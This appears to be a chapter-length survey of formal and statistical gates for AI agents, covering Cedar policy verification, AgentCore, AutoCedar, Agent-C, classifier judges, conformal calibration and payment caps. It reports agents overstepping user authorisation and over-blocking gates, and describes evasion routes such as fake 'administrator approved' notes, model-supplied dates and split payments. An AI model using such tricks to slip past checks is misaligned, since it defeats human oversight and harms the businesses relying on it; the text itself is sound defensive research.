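Cutler and colleagues give an example from TinyTodo. The original policies let every user create lists and view the lists they own, while a `forbid` policy stops interns from creating lists. Someone merges these into one `permit` policy with an exception for interns. The solver finds that the two versions differ and returns a request by Aaron, an intern, to view his own lists. The new exception covers viewing as well as creating. Limiting it to creating fixes the problem.

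Tests can also find such differences, but only among the requests someone tries. Suppose one policy allows refunds below $500 and another allows refunds of $500 or less. They differ only at exactly $500. A tester who tries 1,000 whole-dollar amounts, each chosen at random between $1 and $1,000, would miss the difference about 37% of the time. The solver finds it at once, and if the policies were equivalent, it could prove that too, which no number of tests can do.

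This works because Cedar leaves out many features, including counters and memory. Ray showed that for some rules with counters, no tool can always determine whether the rule ever forbids anything. Groups still required care, because a solver with no constraints on teams might report a counterexample in which teams A and B belong to each other, which cannot happen in real data. A general law against such loops would apply to every possible team, and with laws of that form the solver may never reach an answer. Cedar's translation instead applies the law only to the entities that the policies mention. Cutler and colleagues proved on paper that this rules out both false alarms and missed differences. In their examples, the tools took 75 milliseconds on average to translate and answer a question.

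### Cedar as a gate for agents

AWS now uses Cedar to control agents through AgentCore Policy, which puts the policies in a gateway between the agent and its tools. AgentCore Policy became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). AWS explains the design in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* (2026). The gateway blocks every tool call unless a policy permits it. Software generates the Cedar schema from the tools' descriptions, so the validator can reject a policy that refers to a nonexistent tool or parameter.

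Administrators can write policies in Cedar or describe them in English. A language model translates the English descriptions into Cedar, and Cedar's tools check the result and return any errors to the model. AWS's examples include a refund policy that applies only if a customer's tier is both Gold and Platinum. The author meant "or", but since nobody can have both tiers, the policy never allows anything. Another policy permits bulk discounts for orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which covers every order.

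The tools also check how policies interact when someone attaches them to a gateway. In one example, a `permit` policy allows refunds below $100 for Gold customers, while a `forbid` policy blocks refunds below $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. Each looks reasonable alone, but together they block every refund the first was supposed to allow.

Comparing the old and new versions of a policy can also correct a reader's intuition. In an example from AWS, a bulk-discount policy has an exception for limited-edition products, and someone adds a condition so that the exception applies only to orders of more than 200 items. This narrows the exception, so an order of 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. The tool labels the new version "More permissive", although adding a condition might seem to make the policy stricter. AWS announced in *Introducing Cedar Analysis* that the tools are open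 source, so companies can also use them without AgentCore.

When an agent requests a list of tools, the gateway leaves out those that the policies would always deny. This probably prevents some wasted attempts, and AWS presents it as another layer of protection. The guarantee, however, comes from the check on each call, which would deny a hidden tool anyway. An agent that contacts a service directly, as the one at PocketOS did, bypasses that check.

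### The specification gap

All these checks compare formal policies with each other or look for general signs of error. None of them can detect the specification gap, which is the difference between a policy and what its writers wanted.

AWS's guide *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example with two requirements, that only the user John can process refunds and that "Refunds are limited to $500 or less". The policy below them contains the condition `context.input.amount < 500`, so Cedar would deny a refund of exactly $500. The tools would not flag the error, because the policy is valid and neither allows everything nor forbids everything. The solver would find the difference if someone had also written "$500 or less" correctly in Cedar, but that second version could contain the same mistake.

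This gap makes the policy too strict. The refund rule would have a worse gap without the condition `context.amount > 0`, because a refund of minus $60 is also below the price, and a payment system might treat it as a charge.

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, try to narrow the gap by having a reviewer approve the intent in small pieces before a model writes the policy. The reviewer can be a person or another language model. From the approved pieces, the software calculates two kinds of limit. A floor describes requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling describes the most it may allow. For a given action, let *L* be the requests in any of the floors and *U* the requests within every ceiling. If *P* is the set of requests the policy allows, it must satisfy

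*L ⊆ P ⊆ U.*

Cedar's solver checks both parts over all possible requests. When the written requirements leave a case open, that case lies between *L* and *U*, and the policy may allow or deny it.

In AutoCedar's main example, a musician shares a new album. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. Fans may stream a track after its release. One floor requires the policy to let band members download tracks that are not under embargo. The ceiling limits downloads to band members and the producer, and excludes tracks under embargo. To show a failure, the researchers deleted the embargo rule from a finished policy. The solver returned a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track. AutoCedar then sends the model this counterexample with an instruction to tighten the policy.

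### A wrong schema that passes every check

Floors, ceilings and policies all use the schema's vocabulary. Suppose the schema gives each user a role, such as "band member". The rule for downloads then becomes "the user's role is band member", which lets in the members of every band that uses the service. The floor, ceiling and policy all contain this mistake, so they agree with each other and every later check passes.

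In the actual run, the model proposed a better schema, in which each track belongs to an album, each album to a band, and each band has a set of members. But it described the producer with a yes-or-no attribute of the user, `isProducer`. The policy therefore let anyone who had produced any album download this one, yet it passed all seven checks. Vatsa and colleagues use this case to show how a reviewer can correct a single sentence later. It also shows how easily a reviewer can approve such a schema, because the reviewer in this run, a language model, approved it.

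For a larger test, the researchers prepared 200 cases, each with a written requirement, a schema and a hidden reference policy. AutoCedar produced a policy equivalent to the reference in 178 cases (89.0%). The same model, asked to write the policy directly, did so in 132 (66.0%). Three of AutoCedar's runs did not finish. In each of the other 19 failures, the policy satisfied its floors and ceilings, but at least one of them was wrong. In 17 of these, the policy gave too much access because a floor required it to allow requests that the reference denied.

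The researchers also took 316 requests from the requirements of three real systems, for course registration, conference management and medical records, and had each method write its own schema. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of the requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation's schemas could express 253, and its policies decided 109 of those correctly. Most of the difference comes from the medical system, where direct generation decided only 51 of 189 requests correctly because its schema used very broad actions and resources. On the other two systems, it decided 58 of 64 correctly.

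When the researchers supplied the floors and ceilings themselves, AutoCedar found a policy that satisfied them in all 221 tasks of another benchmark. Current models can reliably meet a formally stated target, so the difficulty lies in stating it. The reported results probably overstate somewhat how well AutoCedar does this, because a language model wrote the 200 requirements from structured descriptions, which makes them more explicit than most real documents. The study did not test how well human reviewers would find the mistakes.

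### Rules that blocked almost every write

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) also used a language model to write Cedar policies, this time for an agent that works with medical records. They started from a document of 88 rules, 23 of which another team had covered with hand-written checks. They used Cedar's tools to check each draft for errors and conflicts, and other language models to assess whether it matched the original text. They also used a model to copy some further restrictions from the other team's software. They then applied the finished policies to recordings of earlier agent runs.

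Many of the runs only read data. Of the runs that tried to write to a record, the policies blocked 94% to 100%, depending on the setting. Mondl and colleagues present this as evidence that their policies cover more of the document than the handwritten checks do.

However, the policies blocked ordinary tasks almost as often as attacks. They blocked all 99 adversarial runs that attempted a write, and 253 of the 259 ordinary runs that did. A policy that prohibited all writing would have blocked every run in both groups. The researchers say they measured coverage, not utility, so their results do not show whether an agent could do its job under these rules.

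The high rate may come from the two rules that applied most often, 416 times each. They require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before any write. The document may well have been meant to require this. But a recorded agent cannot respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation, while a live agent might have asked, received it and continued. The test therefore shows that the recorded agents rarely asked first, but it gives little evidence about whether the policies separate good writes from bad ones.

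The policy files also contain some specification gaps, which the researchers describe in comments. The document tells the agent to confirm whether a duplicate entry is intended, but the recordings contained no such confirmations, so the policy forbids all duplicates. If a nurse measured the same blood pressure twice, the agent could not record the second reading in the same run. The researchers also replaced an earlier version of another rule, which blocked urgent orders even when the user had asked for one, contrary to the document.

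More worryingly for a safety mechanism, the first policy in the set permits everything, and the other policies list exceptions. This reverses Cedar's default, which is to deny. If the policy writers forget to list a dangerous tool, the agent is allowed to use it. Several exceptions also apply only when the surrounding software supplies certain facts about the session. Without those facts, the general permission stands.

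### Rules about order and state

Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests. The refund rule works because the payment software stores the history in the `refunded` attribute. A rule such as "identify the customer before opening an order" requires tracking the agent's calls, so Mondl and colleagues wrote separate code that does this and passes the results to Cedar as facts.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built the history into the language itself. Their system, Agent-C, records each tool call with its arguments and output, along with selected facts about the state of the tools. Its rules use terms such as Before, After and Forall. For tools *P* and *Q*, a Before rule means:

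*for every time t at which the agent calls P and condition φ₁ holds, there is an earlier time t′ < t at which it called Q and condition φ₂ holds.*

In an online shop, *P* might open an order's details and *Q* might look up a customer by email address. Here φ₁ is always true, and φ₂ requires that the lookup returned the order's owner, so an agent that has identified one customer still cannot open another customer's orders.

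When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the history and uses a solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, the call would complete a bad prefix, so Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can keep the text before the faulty call and regenerate from there. Commercial services don't expose enough about the model's probabilities for this, so Agent-C must resend the whole prompt.

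A rule can also use After, for example to require that the agent close every file it opens. No gate can make an agent do this. If the agent stops before meeting such a requirement, Agent-C ends the run with an error. The proof that finished runs comply covers only runs that end without an error.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. For each setting, they added 17 tasks in which the user tries to make the agent break the rules. With Agent-C, every run followed the rules and no attack succeeded. The table shows how the agents performed without Agent-C and how it affected utility.

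| Model and setting | Ordinary runs that followed the rules without Agent-C | Attacks that succeeded without Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 29.4% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 11.8% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 3.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 2.0% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
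| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 13.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 5.9% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

The utility figures show that strict rules do not have to make an agent less useful. A refusal can even help by sending the model back to a step it skipped. But part of the gain comes from the scoring, which counts only tasks completed without breaking a rule. An unrestricted agent therefore got no credit for a task it finished after forgetting to identify the customer. Agent-C was also not always the best option. With Qwen3-32B on airline tasks, an earlier rule system called AgentSpec reached 38.7% utility, though its agents broke the rules in about a fifth of the runs. Agent-C also raised that model's average time on an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

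Even in a more expressive language, a formal rule can still omit part of the written policy. The shop's written policy requires a refund to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The condition Kamath and colleagues give accepts anything identified as a gift card and does not itself check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, though they call their formal version a faithful translation.

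They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules from the policy document. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, these rules gave the same scores as the handwritten ones, with full compliance and 42.1% utility. This is encouraging, but equal scores on 115 tasks do not prove that the two sets of rules are equivalent. Proving that would require comparing them over all possible runs, as Cedar's solver does over all possible requests.

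### Facts that the policy engine takes on trust

The refund rule prevents nothing if the model supplies the price. In AgentCore, the model supplies some of the facts that policies use. AWS says that a customer's tier comes from a signed token, which the model cannot alter, but the order quantity and product types come from the tool call, which the model writes.

In another of AWS's examples, a `forbid` policy blocks refunds more than 90 days after the order date, and AWS states that Cedar will deny any such refund. But the policy reads the date from `context.input.orderDate`, one of the tool's inputs. If the model supplies a recent enough date, whether by mistake or because an email misled it, the prohibition does not apply, even if the order is a year old. To get the intended guarantee, the developer would have to take the date from the shop's own records.

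Other facts are guesses by ordinary software. In the medical system, code outside Cedar searches the user's messages for certain words to determine whether the user has confirmed an action or checked for allergies, and Cedar treats the result as fact. The researchers also wanted to confirm that a patient exists before the agent writes to the record. They could not query the database during a replay, so they checked whether the patient had appeared earlier in the run. Many of their rules search the text of a tool call's arguments instead of checking its effects, so they can miss a harmful action written in a form the rule's author did not expect.

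Accurate facts can also go out of date. A customer who loses Platinum status keeps the old tier in their token until the token expires. Agent-C reads the state of the tools just before each call, but its guarantee holds only if no other process changes that state. A shop with several agents, or with human staff who also issue refunds, does not meet this condition unless it checks and updates the state in one indivisible step, which the refund record also needs.

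## Rules that need judgement

The medical-records policies relied on a keyword search to tell whether a user had confirmed an action. Many rules require such a guess because they contain a term that no program can check exactly. Ray gives three rules for an assistant that handles email and payments. A daily cap on payments to each recipient and a ban on sending after the user revokes access need only counters and a flag. The third rule forbids emailing personal information to anyone outside an approved list. Software can check the list, but deciding whether an email contains personal information takes judgement.

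### What remains of the invariant

Suppose a classifier scores each email from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain personal information, and the gate blocks emails to unlisted recipients that score 0.5 or more. Then "No email scoring 0.5 or more reaches an unlisted recipient" is a hard invariant, but "No personal information reaches an unlisted recipient" is not, because the classifier will sometimes give a low score to an email that contains a lot of it. Ray's theorem on gates assumes that questions like whether an email contains personal information are answered correctly. With a fallible judge such as this classifier, the company gets an error rate instead of a guarantee.

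There may not even be a correct answer. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025), 677 people rated how private various texts were. Their overall agreement score was 0.39, where 1 means full agreement.

A precise definition helps but does not always make an exact check possible. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a model that can produce any text. They prove that a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden, since the program would itself be such an algorithm. No such algorithm exists for the rule "never output code that would delete a file when run", because it would have to predict what any program does. A check that blocks every violation of this rule must also block infinitely many harmless outputs.

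The theorem sets no minimum error rate for ordinary use. A gate that sees each action of the running program can still stop the deletion. For rules about meaning or effect that only a check on text can enforce, Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate, along with the expected use and adversary.

### How many rules can become code

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined how often agent rules are precise enough to check. They first reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety. In 49 (61%), the agent received no safety rules and had to rely on common sense. Another 19 (24%) gave only goals with undefined terms, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill". Seven (9%) stated verifiable rules, and five were unclear.

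Their second study covered the rules for an airline agent (τ²-bench), an in-car assistant (CAR-bench) and a medical-records assistant (MedAgentBench). Code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant rules, or 74%. It could enforce 42 of 51 for the airline agent, 17 of 18 for the in-car assistant and 34 of 57 for the medical-records assistant.

Simple methods were enough for 88 of the 93 rules. The most common was to check a tool call before carrying it out, for example by confirming that the customer owns the ticket they want to cancel. Some rules instead needed a fixed format for the model's output, a confirmation request that ordinary code sends to the user, or a prewritten message. The other five required tracking the order of calls or the flow of information.

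The remaining rules were hard to express in code and fell into four groups. Some concerned tone, such as staying neutral, and others prohibited making up information. A third group set the order of a conversation, such as asking about the customer before the trip. The last group required common sense. For example, the airline agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and someone has to decide what counts as asking.

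The 74% figure probably overstates what code can do for agents in general, because the researchers could only study benchmarks with verifiable rules, and these all concerned agents with narrow jobs. MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so the researchers had language models generate one, the 88-rule document that Mondl and colleagues translated into Cedar.

The rules developers write for coding agents are harder to match with existing controls. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) studied instruction files for Claude Code from 481 public projects. Only about 4% to 16% of the security rules matched a control built into the product, depending on how close the match had to be. "Never run npm publish" has such a control, but the vaguer "Never put customer secrets in logs" does not. Yan counted only controls that need no extra programming, whereas Hong and colleagues allowed new code for each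 rule, so vagueness explains only part of the gap between their results.

### The guardrail experiment

Hong and colleagues then tested GPT-5 on 300 medical-records tasks with three sets of tools. The raw tools let the agent write its own web requests to the records system. The typed tools replaced these with eight specific operations. The third set added guardrails, or coded checks, for 23 rules. The prompt always included the full policy. The researchers also ran 50 tasks in which the user tried to make the agent break a rule.

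| Tools | Unsafe runs, ordinary tasks | Unsafe runs, adversarial tasks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 39% | 78% | 64% |
| Typed | 23% | 62% | 59% |
| Typed, with guardrails | 0% | 0% | 67% |

The 0% rate of unsafe runs follows from the design, because the same checks both define an unsafe run and block it. The rate covers only the 23 coded rules. The researchers had classed 34 rules as enforceable, but the benchmark's software already enforced one, and the other ten needed medical knowledge, such as the right units for a dose. A run could break one of those ten, or any rule that needs judgement, and still count as safe.

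The other two rows are more informative. GPT-5 had every rule in its prompt, yet 23% of its ordinary runs with typed tools were unsafe, including runs in which the agent could not supply information that a check needed. Utility was higher with the guardrails than with either typed or raw tools, though only the gain over typed tools was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues think the refusals helped the agent correct itself, as refusals may also have done with Agent-C.

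### Missed violations and false blocks

Rules that are hard to write as code need a judge, and someone has to choose the score at which the gate blocks an action. A lower threshold misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless actions, and a model's default balance between these errors may not suit the company. In *CI-Work* (2026), a language model judged whether agents had used sensitive information in their output. It matched the majority of human reviewers 88% of the time, and in 38 of its 43 errors it failed to detect sensitive information that the agent had used.

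Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result from statistics, to this choice. For any given information and miss rate, no rule can reduce the rate of false blocks below a certain minimum.

Better information can improve the trade-off. Ray built 123 pairs of identical tool calls. One call in each pair followed an instruction from the user, and the other followed one from untrusted tool output. A judge that saw only the calls could do no better than chance. When told the source, a model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised call as riskier in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 pairs and rated the two calls equally risky in the rest.

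Small error rates add up over a run. If a judge misses a share *β* of violations and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* violating attempts gets through is

*1 − (1 − β)ⁿ.*

If a judge misses 1% of forbidden actions, the chance that it misses at least one in 20 attempts is about 18%. A judge that wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions will interrupt about 92% of compliant runs of 50 steps. These figures are only rough guides because, in practice, a judge that gets one action wrong will often get similar ones wrong too.

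### Judging what the user intended

Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a second model decides whether the user authorised each risky action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The first of the system's two stages, used alone, missed only 6.6% of those cases but wrongly blocked 8.5% of the calls. If errors were independent, the first stage alone would interrupt about 99% of harmless 50-step runs, compared with 18% for the full system.

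In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might overwrite the project's history, which the request relates to but does not clearly authorise. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every improvement came with a larger drawback.

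### What a conformal certificate promises

A company can get a statistical guarantee on missed violations through conformal calibration, which works with any judge, good or bad. Ray's version starts with *m* known violations, each of which the judge scores. Suppose the company accepts a missed violation in at most a share *δ* of runs, and each run has *n* steps. It calculates

*k = (m + 1) × δ / n,*

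rounds *k* down to a whole number, and uses the *k*th lowest score as the threshold. The gate blocks every action that scores at least that high.

If a new violation comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among all *m* + 1 scores. The chance that it scores below the threshold is therefore at most *k* / (*m* + 1), which is at most *δ* / *n*. Over *n* steps, the chances add up to at most *δ*.

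The assumption is called exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new violations would not change their probabilities. The guarantee also holds only on average across possible sets of examples, so a company with an unlucky set may have a miss rate above *δ*.

If *k* rounds down to zero, no threshold is low enough, and the gate has to block everything. This satisfies the certificate because a gate that blocks every action can't miss a violation. To certify a 5% miss rate without blocking everything, a company needs at least 19 known violations for single actions and 399 for runs of 20 steps. Calibrating on whole recorded runs removes the division by *n*, but requires past and future runs to be exchangeable.

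Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 97 of them users' tasks and 35 attackers' goals. The chance that a judge scored a random attack above a random user task ranged from 66% to 86%. With a target of 5%, every judge had to block everything. Each calibration used only half of the 35 attacks, which is too few for that target however good the judge is.

With a target miss rate of 10%, the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of attacks but wrongly blocked 78% of users' tasks. With a target of 20%, it missed 13.8%, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, so the data do not confirm that it met the target. The judges received only the text of each instruction, not its source. A well-designed gate would have that information and should do better.

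### How blocking changes later behaviour

The certificate depends on future violations resembling the examples, but the gate itself can change what the agent does next. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a gate. After the gate blocks an action, one finishes safely and the other may propose a new violation. No recording of ungated runs can distinguish them, so a company has to test its agent with the gate switched on.

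Ray did this with a small agent on 949 attacked AgentDojo cases. A strict gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of all tool calls, and the share of user tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. On office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. A more lenient gate blocked 12% of calls and left 30 successful attacks, a reduction that could be due to chance.

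In a repeat of 389 cases, the lenient gate stopped 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only with the gate on. Ray treats cases like these 22 as direct evidence that blocking redirects the agent. Some may be random variation, because the ungated agent's total fell from 45 to 38 when Ray repeated the same cases.

When Claude Code blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and turns to the user. Retries are still risky under this limit. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that made only dangerous attempts would have about a 43% chance of succeeding before the third block.

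### Why an attacker breaks the calibration

An attacker can choose violations that the judge scores as harmless, and these don't resemble the calibration examples. Ray added a short note to each attack saying that an administrator had already approved it. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. For Gemma-2-9B, the rate rose from 23% to 80%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed slightly fewer attacks with the note, but the difference could be due to chance.

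If rewording can raise the miss rate by at most *η* per step, the bound on unsafe runs grows from *δ* to *δ* + *nη*. A company could compensate by calibrating to the stricter target *δ* / *n* − *η*, but only if it has verified that *η* is smaller than *δ* / *n*. For a 5% target over 20 steps, *η* would have to be below 0.25 percentage points. According to Ray, how to verify such a limit for rewordings that change the text but not the action is an open problem. The payment cap doesn't have this weakness, because its counter doesn't depend on the wording of the request.

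Designers can also limit what an attacker can show the judge. Claude Code's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes tests in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and still missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

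### Replacing the vague term

The designer can often replace the vague term with something a program can check. Ray's email rule becomes exact if it drops the words about personal information and forbids all email to unlisted recipients. Any email that breaks the original rule also breaks the new one, so the guarantee is hard again. But the agent can't send even a harmless reply to a new customer until someone adds the address. Amer and colleagues point out that blocking permitted messages can itself be dangerous, for example if one of them contains a warning. Like the original rule, the new one still lets the agent send one customer's records to another customer on the list.

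Searching for patterns such as card numbers interferes less with ordinary mail, but it can't guarantee that no personal information gets out. In tests reported in *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a rule-based detector found only 7% of the items in the most sensitive categories. A gate built on that detector could guarantee only that it blocks text matching its patterns.

Hong and colleagues suggest enforcing the airline's compensation rule by blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Customers who ask for their money back would then have to use that exact word, and the agent could defeat the purpose of the original rule by telling them to type it. To make an agent collect information in a fixed order, they suggest dividing the conversation between sub-agents that each handle one stage. This enforces the order but requires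 a redesign.

A confirmation request is the usual stand-in for the user's intent. "No deletion without a click" can be a hard invariant, but a click is weak evidence that the user has read the request. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of such requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the auto-mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making a case for auto mode, and the testers may have taken less care because the project was not their own. However, their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This suggests asking for confirmation only for a few important actions.

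A designer can also separate the part of a rule that can be checked from the part that needs judgement. Claude Code now looks up whether a repository is public or private before the agent sends code there, and the classifier uses the result to judge whether the transfer would leak anything. A gate could instead block every transfer to a public repository without any judgement, but then the agent could never publish open-source code.

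## Limits on the size and rate of transactions

The refund rule stops the customer-service agent from refunding more than an order cost, but a hostile email can still make it refund every order in the database. A cap on total refunds limits that loss without requiring a program to judge which customers deserve refunds. Such a cap is probably the closest thing in software to a conservation law, because the agent can't spend more than its allowance, just as a vehicle can't burn more fuel than it has in its tank. Unlike the limit on fuel, though, the cap holds only if software counts every payment.

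### How a cap works

Let *C* be the cap and *S* the amount spent so far, which starts at zero. When the agent requests a payment of amount *a*, the gate takes these steps:

1. It refuses the request if *a* is zero or negative.
2. It refuses the request if *S + a > C*.
3. Otherwise, it adds *a* to *S* and then sends the payment.

The counter *S* can never exceed the cap *C*, because the second step rejects any payment that would take it over. The agent can't pay out more than *S*, because the gate counts each payment before sending it. If the gate crashes between counting and sending, the agent loses some of its allowance but the cap still holds. If the gate sent payments before counting them, a crash could leave a payment uncounted. Because the counter only rises, Ray's method for checking whether a rule ever forbids anything also works for simple caps.

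Companies often limit the size and frequency of payments instead of their total. Let *m* be the largest payment allowed, *r* the number allowed per hour, and *T* the number of hours before someone stops a misbehaving agent. The loss is then at most

*m × r × T.*

If payments are limited to $100 each and 60 an hour, and nobody notices a problem for eight hours, the company can lose at most $48,000. This assumes that the hourly limit applies to every 60-minute period. If the count instead resets at the start of each clock hour, the eight hours from 9:30 to 17:30 include parts of nine clock hours, and the maximum loss rises to $54,000.

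The gate enforces *m* and *r*, but *T* depends on how soon someone checks the agent. If the agent goes wrong on a Friday evening and nobody checks it for 60 hours, the bound is $360,000. A cap on the total is safer because it holds even if nobody ever notices the problem.

The cap also has to be high enough for ordinary business. A shop that refunds $4,000 on a busy day needs a daily cap of at least $4,000, so an attacker could take nearly that much on a quiet day. The theft would also use up the day's allowance, so honest customers would have to wait until the next day or until a person approved their refunds.

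Even a simple limit on each payment can prevent an expensive accident. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) mentions an agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. A limit of $1,000 per transfer would have blocked this, provided the gate could convert tokens into dollars. The source of the exchange rate would then be part of the trusted base.

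### Caps that count the wrong thing

A limit on the size of each payment doesn't limit the total, so an agent with a $100 limit can send $48,000 in 480 payments. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents that buy and sell, lists a version of this among its 12 attack vectors. The attacker divides payments so that each one stays below the threshold in money-laundering rules. Because each payment looks plausible, the harm is visible only in the total.

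A cap for each recipient has a similar gap. If the agent may send $500 to any one account, an attacker with 40 accounts can collect $20,000. The company therefore also needs a cap on the total sent to all recipients. It needs another on the combined spending of all its agents, since ten agents with limits of $5,000 each can spend $50,000.

A daily cap that resets at midnight lets an agent spend twice the limit within minutes. With a cap of $5,000, it can spend $5,000 at 23:59 and another $5,000 at 00:01. A rolling limit prevents this by adding up the payments of the past 24 hours, which requires the gate to store the time of each payment. The gate must also use its own clock, because an agent that supplied the date could get around the limit by giving a later one.

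Negative amounts are even more dangerous. Without the first step in the procedure above, a request for minus $5,000 would pass the second step and reduce *S* by $5,000, so an agent that had spent its whole allowance could spend it again. The refund policy in Cedar also needed a check for positive amounts, but with a cap, a negative request also increases how much the agent can spend later. This can happen even if the payment service rejects the negative payment, because the gate has already changed *S*.

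### Two payments at the same moment

The procedure also assumes that the gate finishes one request before it starts the next. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) illustrate why this matters in *Provable Authority*, using a payment system designed by their company, ChainIT. A finance director lets a purchasing agent pay approved cloud-service vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. When $5,000 of the month's allowance remains, two proposals for $4,000 each arrive at once, and approving both would exceed the monthly limit.

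| Step | Without reservation | With atomic reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Software checks the first proposal | It reads a balance of $5,000 and approves | It sets aside $4,000, which leaves $1,000 |
| Software checks the second proposal | It also reads $5,000 and approves | It finds $1,000 and refuses |
| Total paid | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Result | $3,000 over the limit | $1,000 still available |

"Atomic" means that checking the balance and setting the money aside happen as one indivisible operation. A database can do this with a single command that subtracts $4,000 only if at least $4,000 remains. If the software reads the balance and reserves the money in separate steps, two requests can still read the same balance.

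With reservations, the gate has to track the amount *R* that it has set aside but not yet paid. It approves a new payment only if

*S + R + a ≤ C.*

When a payment goes through, its amount moves from *R* to *S*. If it fails, the gate removes its amount from *R*, and the agent can use that money for something else.

The gate must first confirm that the payment failed. If the payment service does not reply in time, the money may or may not have left the account. Blackburn and colleagues require the software to find out which before it submits anything again, because a blind retry could pay the vendor twice. Releasing the reservation too early could let the agent spend the same $4,000 on something else.

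Reservations also protect the limit while a transaction awaits approval. In another example from the paper, the finance director starts a $60,000 wire transfer that needs a second person's approval, and the system reserves the capacity until both have decided. It ties their approvals to a digest, a short code computed from the payee, the amount and other details. If someone changes the bank account after the first approval, the digest changes and the approvals no longer apply. Blackburn and colleagues describe a design and report no measurements, but the underlying technique is standard in databases.

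A limit can also change between approval and payment. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading order that waits in a queue while the agent's trading limit falls. The proposed system numbers each version of the agent's authority. If it approved the order under version 41 and version 42 is now in force, the final check rejects the order, which then needs a new approval. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker.

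### Sharing a budget with sub-agents

An agent that hands part of its work to another agent often has to hand over part of its budget too. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a Python library that splits the budget between them. If an agent with $100 gives a sub-agent $30, the library leaves the parent with $70. The total stays the same however many times the agents divide it.

Version 0.0.3 broke this rule because it accepted negative amounts. A parent with $100 could "give" a sub-agent minus $50 and end up with $150. The two budgets still added up to $100, but nothing made the sub-agent repay its debt, so the parent could spend the extra $50. The software that ran the agents also ignored a dollar budget once it reached zero. Sikaroudi fixed both faults in version 0.0.4. Both were in the trusted base, so even a perfectly behaved model could not have made up for them.

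Concordat counts tokens and tool calls itself, but it does not include model prices, so the application has to report every dollar spent. The paper's sample refund agent has a budget of 50,000 tokens and ten tool calls. Neither figure limits the size of a refund, and the agent relies on a person to approve each one.

Sikaroudi's experiments tested another part of the library, which withholds tools from the model until a required step has happened. Simulated airline customers told the agent to "just do it" instead of confirming a change. With GPT-4.1, a standard agent went ahead without an explicit "yes" in 13 of 50 tasks. With Claude Haiku 5.5, it did so in 29 of 128 runs. The Concordat agent never did, which follows from the design because the gate and the scoring used the same test for a "yes". With GPT-4.1, the Concordat agent passed 22 tasks and the standard agent passed 20. With Haiku,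 they passed 105 and 112 runs, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

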